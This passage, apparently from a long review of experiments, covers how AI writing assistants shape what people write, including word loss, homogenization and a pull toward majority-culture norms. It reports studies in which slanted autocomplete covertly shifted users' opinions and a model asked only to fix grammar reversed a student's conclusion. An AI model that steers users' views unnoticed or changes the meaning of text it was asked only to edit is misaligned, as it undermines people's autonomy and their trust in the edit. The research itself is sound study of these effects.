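| Captions with a typo (of 436) | 73 | 24 | 27 |
| Votes for "most helpful" (of 327) | 20 | 206 | 101 |

With suggestions always on, captions had an average of 1.14 fewer unpredictable words (95 percent confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). If writers had only substituted suggested words for their own, the number of predictable words would have risen by the same amount. It rose by only 0.38, so writers must also have dropped about three quarters of a word per caption. In an exploratory analysis planned after seeing the data, Arnold and colleagues found about 0.3 fewer adjectives per caption, and nearly half of the missing adjectives were colors.

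People wrote their longest captions without suggestions, when they had to type every letter. That takes the most effort, so laziness doesn't explain very well why they wrote shorter captions with suggestions.

To see whether skipping was a plausible explanation, the researchers checked the 436 captions that people had typed without suggestions. They found 488 places, or about 1.1 per caption, where the system would have offered the word after next, such as "tennis" when the writer was about to type "green". The words that could have been skipped included "red", "white" and "small", but also ones like "a" and "is".

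But skipping of this kind can't fully explain the shorter captions. Writers would have had to skip a word at two thirds of these places to shorten their captions by three quarters of a word. The confident keyboard would have created only 228 such places, or 0.5 per caption, yet captions written with it were 1.26 words shorter than those written without suggestions. Even the low end of the confidence interval for that difference, 0.66 words, is more than 0.5. Some writers presumably skipped several words at once or settled on a simpler caption.

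Showing only high-confidence suggestions did not restore the lost words. Captions written with these suggestions had 0.86 fewer unpredictable words than those written without any, and the small improvement over always showing suggestions could be due to chance. Before the experiment, Arnold and colleagues had raised the possibility that a suggestion attracts more attention when it appears suddenly, and that people rely more on a system that is usually right. When makers raise the confidence threshold to get a higher acceptance rate, halving the number of suggestions may reduce their effect on the text by much less than half. The threshold in this experiment was fairly loose, so one as strict as Smart Compose's might reduce the effect more.

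People preferred having suggestions. When they voted on which keyboard had most helped them with accuracy, specificity and speed, only 6 percent of the votes went to the one without suggestions. They also found writing with suggestions less tiring, and slower typists gained speed. Suggestions also helped by reducing typos. A keyboard maker who relied on users' opinions would have no reason to suspect that the captions had lost detail. The word counts don't show whether readers would have missed that detail.

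This was an early result with a small model. It had learned only from photo captions, could not see the photo, and guessed the next word correctly 46 percent of the time. The keyboard had no autocorrect, which may have made people readier to tap a suggestion. Also, 48 participants who ignored the suggestions in a practice round got a message encouraging them to try again and use them. Arnold and colleagues argue that this affects how much people used suggestions, not what happens when they use them. But the average loss of about one word depends on both, so people who use suggestions less at home would probably lose less. The researchers do not claim that commercial keyboards have effects of this size.

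Longer suggestions may have larger effects. In a dissertation that covers this and related experiments, Arnold (2020) concluded that phrase suggestions made writing even more predictable than word suggestions did.

### An essay experiment that found no difference

By contrast, a test of a commercial product found no noticeable difference in length, structure or complexity between essays written with and without it. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study Implications of Google Smart Compose* describes the 2024 experiment, in which 119 people had 25 minutes to write about whether hard work or luck matters more for success. One group used an ordinary word processor and the other used Smart Compose. Robert Cummings, one of the researchers, said the two groups were "dead even" in complexity.

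Participants took longer to read and accept a suggestion than to edit or reject one. Cummings interpreted this as a sign that they were careful about using words that were not their own. If so, they may have accepted mostly what they already meant to write, as Google's designers intended.

The result is less of a contradiction than it seems. Replacing "hitter" with "man" would hardly change an essay's length or structure, and the university's account mentions no measure of how predictable the words were. The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects. With about 60 people in each group, it had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. In the caption experiment, each person wrote with all three keyboards, which makes small differences easier to detect.

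Thai Le, another of the researchers, raised the possibility that people have become used to the machine's phrasing. In that case, the group without suggestions might already have been writing somewhat like Smart Compose, and comparing the two groups would not show that influence. Still, this is the only experiment here on a widely used completion tool, and it does not support the idea that such tools dramatically change an essay written in one sitting.

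### Restaurant reviews with a positive slant

A suggested phrase can carry an opinion as well as a choice of words. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos used a system trained on Yelp restaurant reviews, with equal numbers for each star rating so that praise would not dominate. Even so, in 164 of 263 cases, raters judged the phrase it suggested for the start of a sentence more positive than what the reviewer had written. One possible reason is that negative reviews often begin with something nice. Single-word suggestions had no clear slant.

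The researchers then built two versions of the system. For each suggestion, both versions selected from 400 likely phrases. One chose the most positive phrases and the other the most negative, as long as they were not much less likely than the system's usual choices. Each of 38 people wrote four reviews of restaurants they had visited, two with each version. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that people would not take them as instructions.

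Raters scored each sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content and separately for negative content. Positive content averaged 1.22 with the positive version and 0.98 with the negative one. That gap is 77 percent of the estimated difference between reviews of restaurants that the writers had rated one star apart. It is a little over a third of a standard deviation, so it is easy to overlook in a single review.

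Negative content did not differ significantly between the two versions. This may be because even the negative version's phrases were slightly positive on average. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it shows that the slant of suggestions affects what people write, but not how far either version moved people from what they would have written alone.

Participants made more favorable comments about the positive version. One wrote of the shortcuts, "They definitely make my writing more generic, but I don't mind that." At least one participant guessed that the researchers were interested in sentiment, so the result may partly reflect demand effects, in which people change their behavior because they have guessed what a researcher wants. The direction of the result is believable, but its size is uncertain because the study had only 38 participants.

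### Adopting the assistant's opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* used a much larger group and a much stronger slant. It asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The others saw completions from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The model had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The system repeated the instruction just before the writer's last sentence, because otherwise the model tended to follow a writer who argued strongly for the other side.

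People with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 toward its side. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size, called *d*, of 0.5. This means that a randomly chosen person with the assistant would lean further toward its side than a randomly chosen person who wrote alone about 64 percent of the time.

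The accepted wording itself may account for most of this. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting anything, shared 25 percent with the assistant and accepted 11.5 percent whole. Raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences the model suggested argued the intended side, as did 62 percent of the sentences that it completed. We can assume that accepted text had the same shares, count the rest as neutral, and suppose that these sentences would otherwise have averaged −0.10, like the control group's. The favorable assistant would then move the average by

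$$0.115 \times 0.96 + 0.25 \times 0.72 = 0.29.$$

The same calculation for the critical assistant gives 0.22. These figures are probably too high, because people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text. But they show that a post's stance can change a good deal without the writer's opinion changing.

Haste was part of the cause. The average moved by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, compared with 0.20 (*d* = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, so the slower writers may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about the topic. Still, the effect among slower writers suggests that convenience wasn't the only cause.

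The researchers later asked participants whether social media is good for society, to see if their opinions had changed too. Thirty-five percent of those who had written alone said yes, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant. The effect sizes for opinion were 0.22 for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the writing. An effect of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person who had used the favorable assistant would hold a more favorable view than a randomly chosen person who had written alone about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the assistant had no effect.

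Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the assistant disagreed with them, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20 percent thought it had influenced their argument. When asked what the experiment was about, only about 14 percent mentioned effects on people's opinions, so it is unlikely that many participants changed their answers to please the researchers. The survey came in the same session, so it is harder to say how long the change lasted.

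A 2026 follow-up by an overlapping team addressed some of these weaknesses. In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Those who saw completions in favor of testing ended up closer to that position than those who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their opinions shifted less. So the effect doesn't seem to come only from learning new arguments, although completions also present an argument when the writer needs one.

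The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions on four issues, including the death penalty and fracking, weeks beforehand. People who wrote with the assistant shifted toward its side, while people who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

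About 30 percent of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and Dolan reports that even their opinions shifted. If so, a log of accepted suggestions would miss part of an assistant's influence. But the lead researcher, Sterling Williams-Ceci, said that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean only that the average shifted with these people counted in it. Participants also chose whether to accept suggestions, so a comparison between those who accepted none and everyone who wrote alone is not fully randomized.

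These experiments show what a deliberately one-sided assistant can do when people use it once. They don't show the effect of ordinary assistants, which may be less one-sided but which people use every day.

### When the assistant writes most of the essay

An assistant can affect a writer's conclusion even when no one has told it to argue for anything. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 people who could use a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, however they liked. The researchers counted 28 of them as light users, who said the chatbot had produced less than 40 percent of their text, and 12 of these refused to have it write any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

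Heavy users were nearly 70 percent more likely than the 45 people who wrote alone to write an essay that stayed neutral. This is a relative increase, so it would raise a share of 30 percent, for example, to about 51 percent. Heavy users' essays also had about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote alone drew more on their own experience. Light users' essays resembled those written alone.

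Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else and reported struggling just as much with the writing. A company that measured only satisfaction would not learn that these writers felt their essays sounded less like them.

The main weakness is that people chose whether to be heavy users. Someone with no firm view about money might both write a neutral essay and gladly let a chatbot do the work. This could explain the whole increase only if about five in six of the people who would have been neutral anyway became heavy users, compared with half of everyone with access. That seems unlikely, but a weaker tendency could explain part of the increase. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with the 45 who did not would avoid the problem, because access was random.

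The groups were small, and Abdulhai and colleagues give two different p-values for the result, 0.017 and "less than 0.036", both below the usual cutoff of 0.05. They also used a language model to classify the essays. A neutral answer to this question may also be thoughtful, so the increase doesn't mean the essays were worse. It does suggest that some took a less definite position than their writers otherwise would have.

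### Rewrites that change the meaning

To avoid self-selection, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

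The researchers tried five kinds of request, from a general revision to fixing only the grammar. The models changed the text far more than the students did. One measure compares how often two texts use each word. It is 0 when the word frequencies are identical and rises as they overlap less. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, which changed the least of the three models, averaged 0.476, and many by GPT-5 mini scored above 0.7. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. In the students' own revisions, such changes were typically under 5 percent.

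One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that perhaps America was not ready for them. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct the grammar, it reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

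Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion in this way. Their main evidence that meaning shifted is that the embeddings of the models' versions moved much further from the first drafts than those of the students' versions, even when the models were asked only to correct grammar. But embeddings can also reflect style, which the models had changed a great deal, so a large movement doesn't prove that the essay now argues something else. A count of reversed conclusions would be stronger evidence.

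The requests for grammar alone were also flawed because they came with the expert's comments, which often called for changes to the content. A model could reasonably have tried to follow both. The comments probably aren't the main explanation, because the researchers found that including them reduced the models' tendency to pull the essays in a common direction. Emotional language also changed more without the comments.

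Because the revisions were both more emotional and more analytical, the researchers suggest that training on ratings may teach models to write whatever convinces most people, but they did not test this. The experiment also gave the student no chance to reject the new sentences, so it measures how a draft changes when nobody checks the rewrite.

For an example from professional life, Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. They chose about 9,000 papers that had one review entirely by a person and one entirely by a model, according to detection software. People were 58 percent more likely to criticize a paper's clarity, while the generated reviews were 136 percent more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results. The generated reviews also gave higher scores, averaging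 4.43 compared with 4.13. (The paper's abstract describes this gap as a full point, but it is only 0.3.)

Both reviews were of the same paper, so the gap might come from differences between reviewers but not from differences between papers. Someone who breaks the rules to save time may be less interested in the paper or more lenient to begin with. The software can also misclassify reviews. To separate the model's influence from the reviewer's, researchers would need to know what scores these reviewers would have given on their own. They could, for example, ask for a score before the reviewer opens the chatbot.

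## How texts by different writers become more alike

An assistant can help every writer and still make their texts more alike, because many people draw on the same source. Suppose 100 people each have to invent a plot for a story about the sea. Without help, each person thinks of two plots and chooses one. If the group draws on 100 equally likely plots, two people have a 1 percent chance of choosing the same one. Now suppose an assistant shows each person five plots, picked at random from the same ten, all slightly better than the writers' own. If everyone uses one of the suggested plots, each writer has had more plots to choose from and ends up with a better one, but the chance that two writers choose the same plot rises to 10 percent.

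*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards that offer cryptic advice to people who are stuck. Each person's own ideas were about as varied with one aid as with the other, but different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT. The deck is a shared source too, so sharing a source isn't enough to make ideas converge. Presumably, people have to work out for themselves what a cryptic card means, while ChatGPT gives them the idea itself.

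Most assisted texts come only partly from the assistant, which limits how alike they become. Suppose the assistant writes a share *s* of every text, and we measure the similarity of two texts by comparing each sentence in one with each sentence in the other. The average similarity is then

$$S = (1-s)^2 H + 2s(1-s)X + s^2 M,$$

where *H* is the similarity between two sentences by people, *X* between a person's sentence and the assistant's, and *M* between two of the assistant's. If *H* and *X* are 0.2 and *M* is 0.5, texts that take a third of their sentences from the assistant have an average similarity of 0.23. Texts that take two thirds have 0.33. Doubling the share quadruples the increase, because the extra similarity arises only where the assistant's words in one text meet its words in another.

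### Essays with and without preference training

Padmakumar and He ran the closest test of whether preference training makes assisted writing more alike. They hired 38 freelance writers, all native English speakers in the United States, to write short opinion essays on questions such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order and each on a different topic. Of the two models, only InstructGPT had gone through preference training. The experiment produced ten essays per topic in each condition, or 300 in all.

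Writers using a model had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay, but they could reject all of them. Padmakumar and He set both models to a high temperature, 0.9, so that a low setting would not make the suggestions repetitive. To compare the essays' arguments as well as their wording, they used another language model to summarize each essay in about seven key points.

The researchers measured similarity mainly with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. The last two rows of the table show the share of phrases or key points that repeat one already counted, calculated from the researchers' diversity scores. The share for key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same. The researchers tried four cutoffs for this, and the table uses one of them.

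| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | – | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Share of the essay written by the model | – | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Similarity of the suggestions in one menu | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Similarity of key points in different essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Five-word phrases that are repeats | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Key points that are repeats | 5.9% | 7.3% | 12.3% |

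Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those in either other group, but their similarity score rose by only 8 percent. The small size of the increase is less surprising given that the model wrote about a third of each essay. By the simple formula above, only about a tenth of the comparison between two such essays is between passages that the model wrote. With GPT-3, the score rose by about a third as much, and the essays did not differ significantly from those written alone.

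Writers accepted suggestions from both models equally often (first row), so a maker relying on the acceptance rate could not have told from that rate that one model made essays more alike. But neither model had been trained on accepted suggestions, so the experiment tests the effect of preference training, not of optimizing for acceptance.

The models also differed in ways other than preference training. The version of GPT-3 dated from 2020, while the version of InstructGPT dated from late 2022 and used a newer base model also trained on a large amount of computer code. Before using people's ratings, OpenAI had trained its instruction-following models to imitate example answers, which could also narrow their output. The raters' bias toward familiar text is therefore a plausible explanation for the sameness, but this comparison can't isolate its effect. A cleaner experiment would give writers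 the same model before and after preference training.

Padmakumar and He traced the sameness to the text that InstructGPT supplied. The similarity of suggestions within a menu is only indirect evidence, because different writers may still have seen different menus. More directly, the key points that InstructGPT contributed were more alike across essays than those from GPT-3. The sentences people wrote themselves showed the same pattern of repeated phrases whether or not they had a model. In these essays, people borrowed some similar text but didn't start to write more alike on their own. The writers had only one to three sessions, so regular use might have a different effect.

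Some of the repeated wording came from the essay question, which was whether people who don't keep up with the news are bad citizens. "Keep up with the news" appeared 14 times in the InstructGPT essays and 6 times in those written alone. Readers may not care much if a model echoes the question, but repeated key points also doubled, which suggests that the arguments converged as well. That result depends partly on the language model that wrote the summaries, which could have described the same argument in different words or different arguments in the same words.

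The result is less clear for individual topics, where each group had only ten essays. Padmakumar and He also used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words, so it also counts synonyms as similar. For whole essays written alone and with InstructGPT, Rouge-L and BERTScore each showed a significant difference on seven of the ten topics, and they agreed on six. For key points, Rouge-L showed a difference on five or six topics (one entry seems to contain a misprint) and BERTScore on four, and they agreed on three at most. The tests also treat each essay's score as independent, although every comparison between two essays counts toward both scores, so they probably overstate the certainty. The finding on repeated key points is less affected by this problem because it comes from a test that shuffled whole essays between the groups 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce so large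 a gap.

### Better stories that resemble one another

People's writing can become more alike even if the assistant writes none of the final text. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A third had no AI, another third could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Most people who could ask for an idea did, including 93 of the 98 who could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

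Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1 percent and for usefulness by 9.0 percent. Usefulness meant whether the story suited its audience and could become a published book. Raters also found these stories better written and more enjoyable. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4 percent and usefulness ratings by 3.7 percent.

The benefits went mainly to less creative people. Before writing, everyone named ten words as different from one another as possible, and the distance between the words' embeddings was used to measure their creativity. Access to five ideas barely helped high scorers, but it raised the novelty of low scorers' stories by 10.7 percent and their usefulness by 11.5 percent, which brought them level with high scorers' stories.

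The stories by people with access to AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity was 0.87 points higher with access to one AI idea and 0.72 points higher with access to five. They describe these increases as 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the 8.1-point range between the least and most typical stories in the group without AI. This doesn't mean that the stories became 10 percent more similar. The range depends on only two stories, so one very atypical story in that group would have made the same increases look smaller.

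Raters judged each story on its own, so they could find the stories more novel even though the stories were more alike. An idea can seem fresh to someone who hasn't read the other stories that use it. Stories written with access to one AI idea were also 4.3 points more similar to the AI's idea than stories written without AI, about five times the increase in similarity between stories. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap makes sense if people got different ideas, since following an idea closely makes two stories alike only to the extent that the ideas are alike.

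Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. A writer who gives up the assistant gets lower ratings and adds only one unusual story to the collection. It is less certain whether readers are worse off. Someone who reads one story gets a better one, but an editor choosing twenty for an anthology might find them repetitive. Each rater read only six stories and did not rate them as a collection. Some of the convergence may also come from writers learning what suits a young audience, since the usefulness rating was designed to reward stories that do.

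### The average across experiments

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined the results of 19 studies published between 2022 and early 2026. Each study compared people using generative AI with people working alone, and measured how similar their ideas, texts or images were. Some studies measured this with embeddings, and others asked experts to judge the variety. The studies contributed 61 effect sizes. Results from the same study tend to agree because they share participants and methods, so the researchers used a three-level model, which separates variation within studies from variation between them.

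The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of *d* = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group is higher than one from the other group about 59 percent of the time. The result persisted when the researchers varied the analysis, and they found no sign that it came from journals preferring to publish positive results.

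Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, explains that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker when they listed unusual uses for a paperclip, which leaves more room for different answers. The researchers found no strong evidence of differences between the paperclip type of task, writing and visual art. This variation makes the average a risky forecast for a particular writing assistant, especially since Padmakumar and He got different results from two models in the same editor.

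An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found an average loss of variety more than twice as large. It estimated that people working with AI performed better by 0.27 standard deviations, but that the diversity of their ideas fell by 0.86. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on which studies are included in the average, and it also depends on how each study measures similarity. Scoring every pair of texts generally gives a different standard deviation from scoring each person against the group, so the same change in the texts produces a different *d*.

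The studies can also measure different kinds of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) distinguishes between how many kinds of idea a collection contains, how evenly they occur and how much they differ. An average distance between embeddings can fail to reflect the loss of rare ideas. If three stories in a hundred each have a unique plot, and an assistant replaces those plots with the most common one, three kinds of story disappear but the average barely changes.

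De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that a subtle effect could still be consequential if many people use similar systems. Average similarity should rise faster than the number of users. If a tenth of writers use an assistant, both writers are users in only 1 percent of all pairs, but this rises to 25 percent if half use one and 81 percent if nine tenths do. If similarity rises only between users, though, the average increase across all pairs can't exceed the increase for a pair of users, however many people use an assistant. But a larger collection contains more near-duplicates. If an assistant raises the chance that two cover letters share an opening sentence from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, an employer with 1,000 letters, and therefore 499,500 pairs, can expect about 750 matching pairs instead of 500.

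Using different assistants might not prevent this. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers resembled one another significantly more than the people's did. Unlike the tests in *Artificial Hivemind*, this experiment compared chatbots with people, although naming uses for everyday objects is very different from writing a letter.

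Such experiments usually give everyone the same task. Outside the laboratory, two people rarely write about the same thing, so writing assistants may hardly change how similar all the emails sent on a given day are. The results apply better to job applications, product reviews and student essays, where many people write about the same thing and someone reads their texts side by side.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small but significant loss of variety in studies comparing published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became widespread. In a few other studies, people's work remained more alike on new tasks after they had stopped using AI. If this effect lasted, a person's unassisted writing would no longer show how they would have written had they never used AI. Both findings rest on few studies, and the researchers treat them as tentative.

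### Email replies and the amount of help

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most research on the subject, a person remains responsible for the text while AI supplies suggestions. The more of the text an assistant writes, the more alike the results should be. Chen and Chan's 2024 experiment with advertisements, summarized in *Diverse AI Personas*, fits this. The advertisements' similarity in meaning rose by 60 percent when people had AI write them and by 32 percent when people had AI review them. Both kinds of help also made the advertisements more effective.

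*Content-Driven Local Response* compared different amounts of AI help with writing emails. In the experiment, 126 people each answered nine emails on their phones: three with no AI, three with a tool that generated a whole reply, and three with a tool that suggested sentences and offered an optional rewrite of the draft. Before each reply, people read a short briefing that gave the information to include, such as that they were not free on a certain date, but left the wording to them. The AI couldn't see the briefing.

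For each email, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of all replies written in the same way.

| | No AI | Sentence tool, no rewrite | Sentence tool, with rewrite | Whole reply generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between replies | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| Length in characters | 303 | 391 | 524 | 536 |
| Errors per 1,000 characters | 3.75 | 2.60 | 1.47 | 1.76 |
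| Different word pairs per word | 0.950 | 0.915 | 0.927 | 0.930 |

Every form of help made the replies more alike, and more help generally went with more similarity. People chose whether to use the rewrite button, so the two middle columns may also reflect differences between people or emails. The comparison of no AI with a generated reply doesn't have this problem, because everyone wrote replies both ways.

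Corrected spelling and grammar probably explain little of the increase. Multiplying the average error rate by the average length gives roughly 1.1 errors in a reply written alone and 1.0 in one written with the sentence tool and no rewrite, yet similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.68. The replies with AI had fewer errors per character largely because they were longer.

The added length is a more likely explanation. With the tool that generated whole replies, people pressed an average of 147 keys per email and sent 536 characters, so the model wrote most of the text. Some of that text was conventional greetings and closings. Every generated reply had a greeting, and all but one had a closing, while 8.5 percent of the replies people wrote alone lacked a greeting and 14.3 percent lacked a closing. Recipients may well prefer an email with both, but most people included them without help, so greetings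 and closings can't explain much of the difference either.

The last row of the table measures variety within a single reply, and the tools rank differently on it. Replies written with the sentence tool repeated more of their own word pairs than generated replies did, but they were less similar to other people's replies. The differences in repetition are small and may partly reflect length.

The shared briefing must have made all the replies somewhat alike. But the extra similarity with AI did not come from following the briefing more closely, since replies written with AI left out key information more often. People left out a key piece of information in 13 percent of the replies they wrote without AI, 18 percent of those they wrote with the tool that generated whole replies, and 23 percent of those they wrote with the sentence tool. When people let the AI write a full reply without giving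 it any instructions, 49 percent of the replies lacked something important.

Only 5 of the 126 participants preferred to write without AI, although participants felt more in control without it. They sent 78 percent of the generated replies without editing them, and did not edit 92 percent of the sentence suggestions they accepted. Both tools succeeded when measured by acceptance, retention or satisfaction, although the replies had become more alike and more of them were missing information.

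### What polishing removes

Less variety isn't a loss if the differences gave readers no information. Two people may use different numbers of exclamation marks out of habit, and an editor who evens this out could make their messages easier to understand. To find out whether polishing removes useful differences, Chen and Chen (2026) tested how well a reader could still judge a writer's attitude afterwards, in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*. The title refers to audio compressors, which narrow the gap between loud and soft sounds.

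They took messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress, and asked four freely downloadable language models to polish them. The usual request was to polish the message before sending it and keep its meaning. For each quality, a program trained on the original messages and their ratings then acted as the reader. Chen and Chen calculated how well its scores matched the human ratings before and after polishing:

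$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{correlation on polished messages}}{\text{correlation on original messages}}.$$

For toxicity, the correlation fell from 0.83 on the original messages to 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, polished them, so retention was 42 percent. Retention for politeness was 67 percent. The program could still detect irony and identify a message's topic almost as well as before. In one example, a mildly dismissive comment originally scored 0.33 for toxicity and an openly hostile one scored 0.93. After polishing, the dismissive comment scored higher, at 0.04 compared with 0.01.

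The loss depended on how much of the text the model changed. Across fourteen combinations of model and request, retention fell by about 9.7 percentage points for toxicity and 7.8 for politeness for every 10 percent of a message that the model changed, but by less than one point for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic. Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, changed only about 10 percent of the text and retained 94 percent of the toxicity signal. Writers who want a light edit may therefore lose very little with the right model.

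Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. For comparison, Chen and Chen translated the messages into German and back, which changed about 21 percent of the text. At the average rate, this should have lowered retention for toxicity by about 20 points, but it fell by only 8. The polishing models specifically removed things that good writers are supposed to avoid. Llama-3.1-8B deleted profanity from 82 percent of the messages that contained it, and deleted repeated punctuation from 84 percent. These are often the clearest signs of how angry a writer is.

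If an assistant made every message more polite by the same amount, experienced readers could learn to allow for it. But if it turns both a furious complaint and a mild one into "I was disappointed by the service", no reader can tell which was which. To distinguish these possibilities, Chen and Chen retrained the program on polished messages. It recovered 39 percent of what it had lost on toxicity and 54 percent on politeness. The remaining loss suggests that messages with different attitudes had become too similar to tell apart, although a better reader might recover more.

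The readers in these tests were programs, and the models were fairly small and handled each message without the rest of the conversation. People who know the sender or can see what the message replies to might do better. The lost hostility also may not be a harm, since someone who asks for an angry message to be polished may want to sound less angry, and the recipient may be grateful.

The loss matters more to a moderator looking for abuse. Chen and Chen simulated a moderator's program that ranked messages by toxicity when half of the senders had polished theirs. It put 73 percent of the most hostile unpolished messages in the top tenth, but only 6 percent of the most hostile polished ones. Llama-3.1-8B made both calm and distressed writers sound more upset, however, and it had a larger effect on the calm ones. Someone deciding whom to help first would see more distress overall and a smaller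 difference between the people who needed help and those who didn't.

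## Why suggestions pull writing toward majority-culture norms

As texts become more alike, some writers may change more than others. If most of the people whose writing and ratings shaped an assistant make requests directly, its suggestions will tend to be direct. A writer from a culture where people usually make requests indirectly would change more by accepting them than a writer who was already direct.

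### How an average favors the largest group

The pull toward majority-culture norms starts with the model's training text. In an interview for *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), the sociolinguist Maria Kuteeva points out that much of this text comes from websites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which overrepresent young men in rich Western countries.

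Tuning for average acceptance can add to the pull toward majority-culture norms, because an average weights each group by its size. Suppose 80 of an assistant's users belong to a majority culture and 20 to a minority, and all of them are asking a boss for time off. If the maker tries two suggestions, "I would be grateful if I could take leave" and "I'll be taking leave", the majority as a group counts four times as much as the minority in each suggestion's average acceptance.

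| Suggestion shown to everyone | Majority accepting (of 80) | Minority accepting (of 20) | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would be grateful if I could take leave" | 40 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 50% |
| "I'll be taking leave" | 48 (60%) | 4 (20%) | 52% |

A maker who judges suggestions by their overall acceptance rate will choose the second one, even though it lowers acceptance among minority users from 50 to 20 percent. With these group sizes, a gain of one percentage point in the majority outweighs any loss of less than four points in the minority. If half the minority users then stop using the assistant, and the remaining users keep accepting suggestions at the same rate, overall acceptance rises again, to 56 percent.

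Checking acceptance in each group separately, as Ziegler and colleagues advised for code, would expose the loss in this example. It wouldn't help if minority users accepted suggestions for reasons other than preference, such as doubting their own English. If 11 of the 20 accepted "I'll be taking leave" because they assumed the assistant's wording was more correct, acceptance would have risen in both groups, even if all 20 preferred the other wording.

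Preference training weights groups in the same way. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model fitted to everyone's ratings learns the average

$$p^* = \sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u,$$

where $p_u$ is the share of group *u* that prefers one answer to another and $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the raters. Suppose 70 percent of majority raters and 10 percent of minority raters prefer a direct opening. With the same 80 to 20 split, the average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58 percent. By the earlier formula for ideal preference training, a model with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) would then write the direct opening 96 percent of the time, for everyone.

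Chakraborty and colleagues saw something like this in an experiment with film reviews. Most raters wanted positive text and the rest wanted concise text. The trained model wrote very positive sentences and ignored concision. But group size isn't the only factor. In one test in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), a follow-up to this work, answers scored better by the minority's standards than by the majority's.

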